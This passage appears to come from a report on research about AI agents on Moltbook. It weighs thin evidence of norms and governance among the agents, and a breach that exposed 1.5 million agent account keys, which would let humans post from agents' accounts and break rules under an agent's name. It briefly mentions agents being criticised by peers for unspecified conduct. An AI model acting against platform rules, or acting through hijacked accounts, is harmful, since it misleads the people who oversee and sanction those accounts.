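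These replies are peer criticism, and neither study shows that the criticised agents changed their behaviour. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* suggests using records of what agents actually did to investigate this. Language models also learn in training to warn people about risky instructions, so an agent might write the same reply on any website. The reply would then be poor evidence of a norm specific to Moltbook.

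Moltbook also offers little evidence about formal enforcement. Ruan describes the wider OpenClaw ecosystem as having "almost no active governance" and finds at most 19 per cent of the 64 institutional functions on his checklist in place. He adapted the checklist from a sociological theory himself and based his assessment on public documents, so the percentage is less informative than the general conclusion.

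Readers cannot be certain that an agent wrote a given post. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title describes Moltbook as a social network "any human can control". Ruan reports that a data breach exposed 1.5 million keys that agents use to access their accounts. Anyone with such a key could break a rule from the agent's account, and a platform that sanctioned the account would punish an owner who had not broken the rule.
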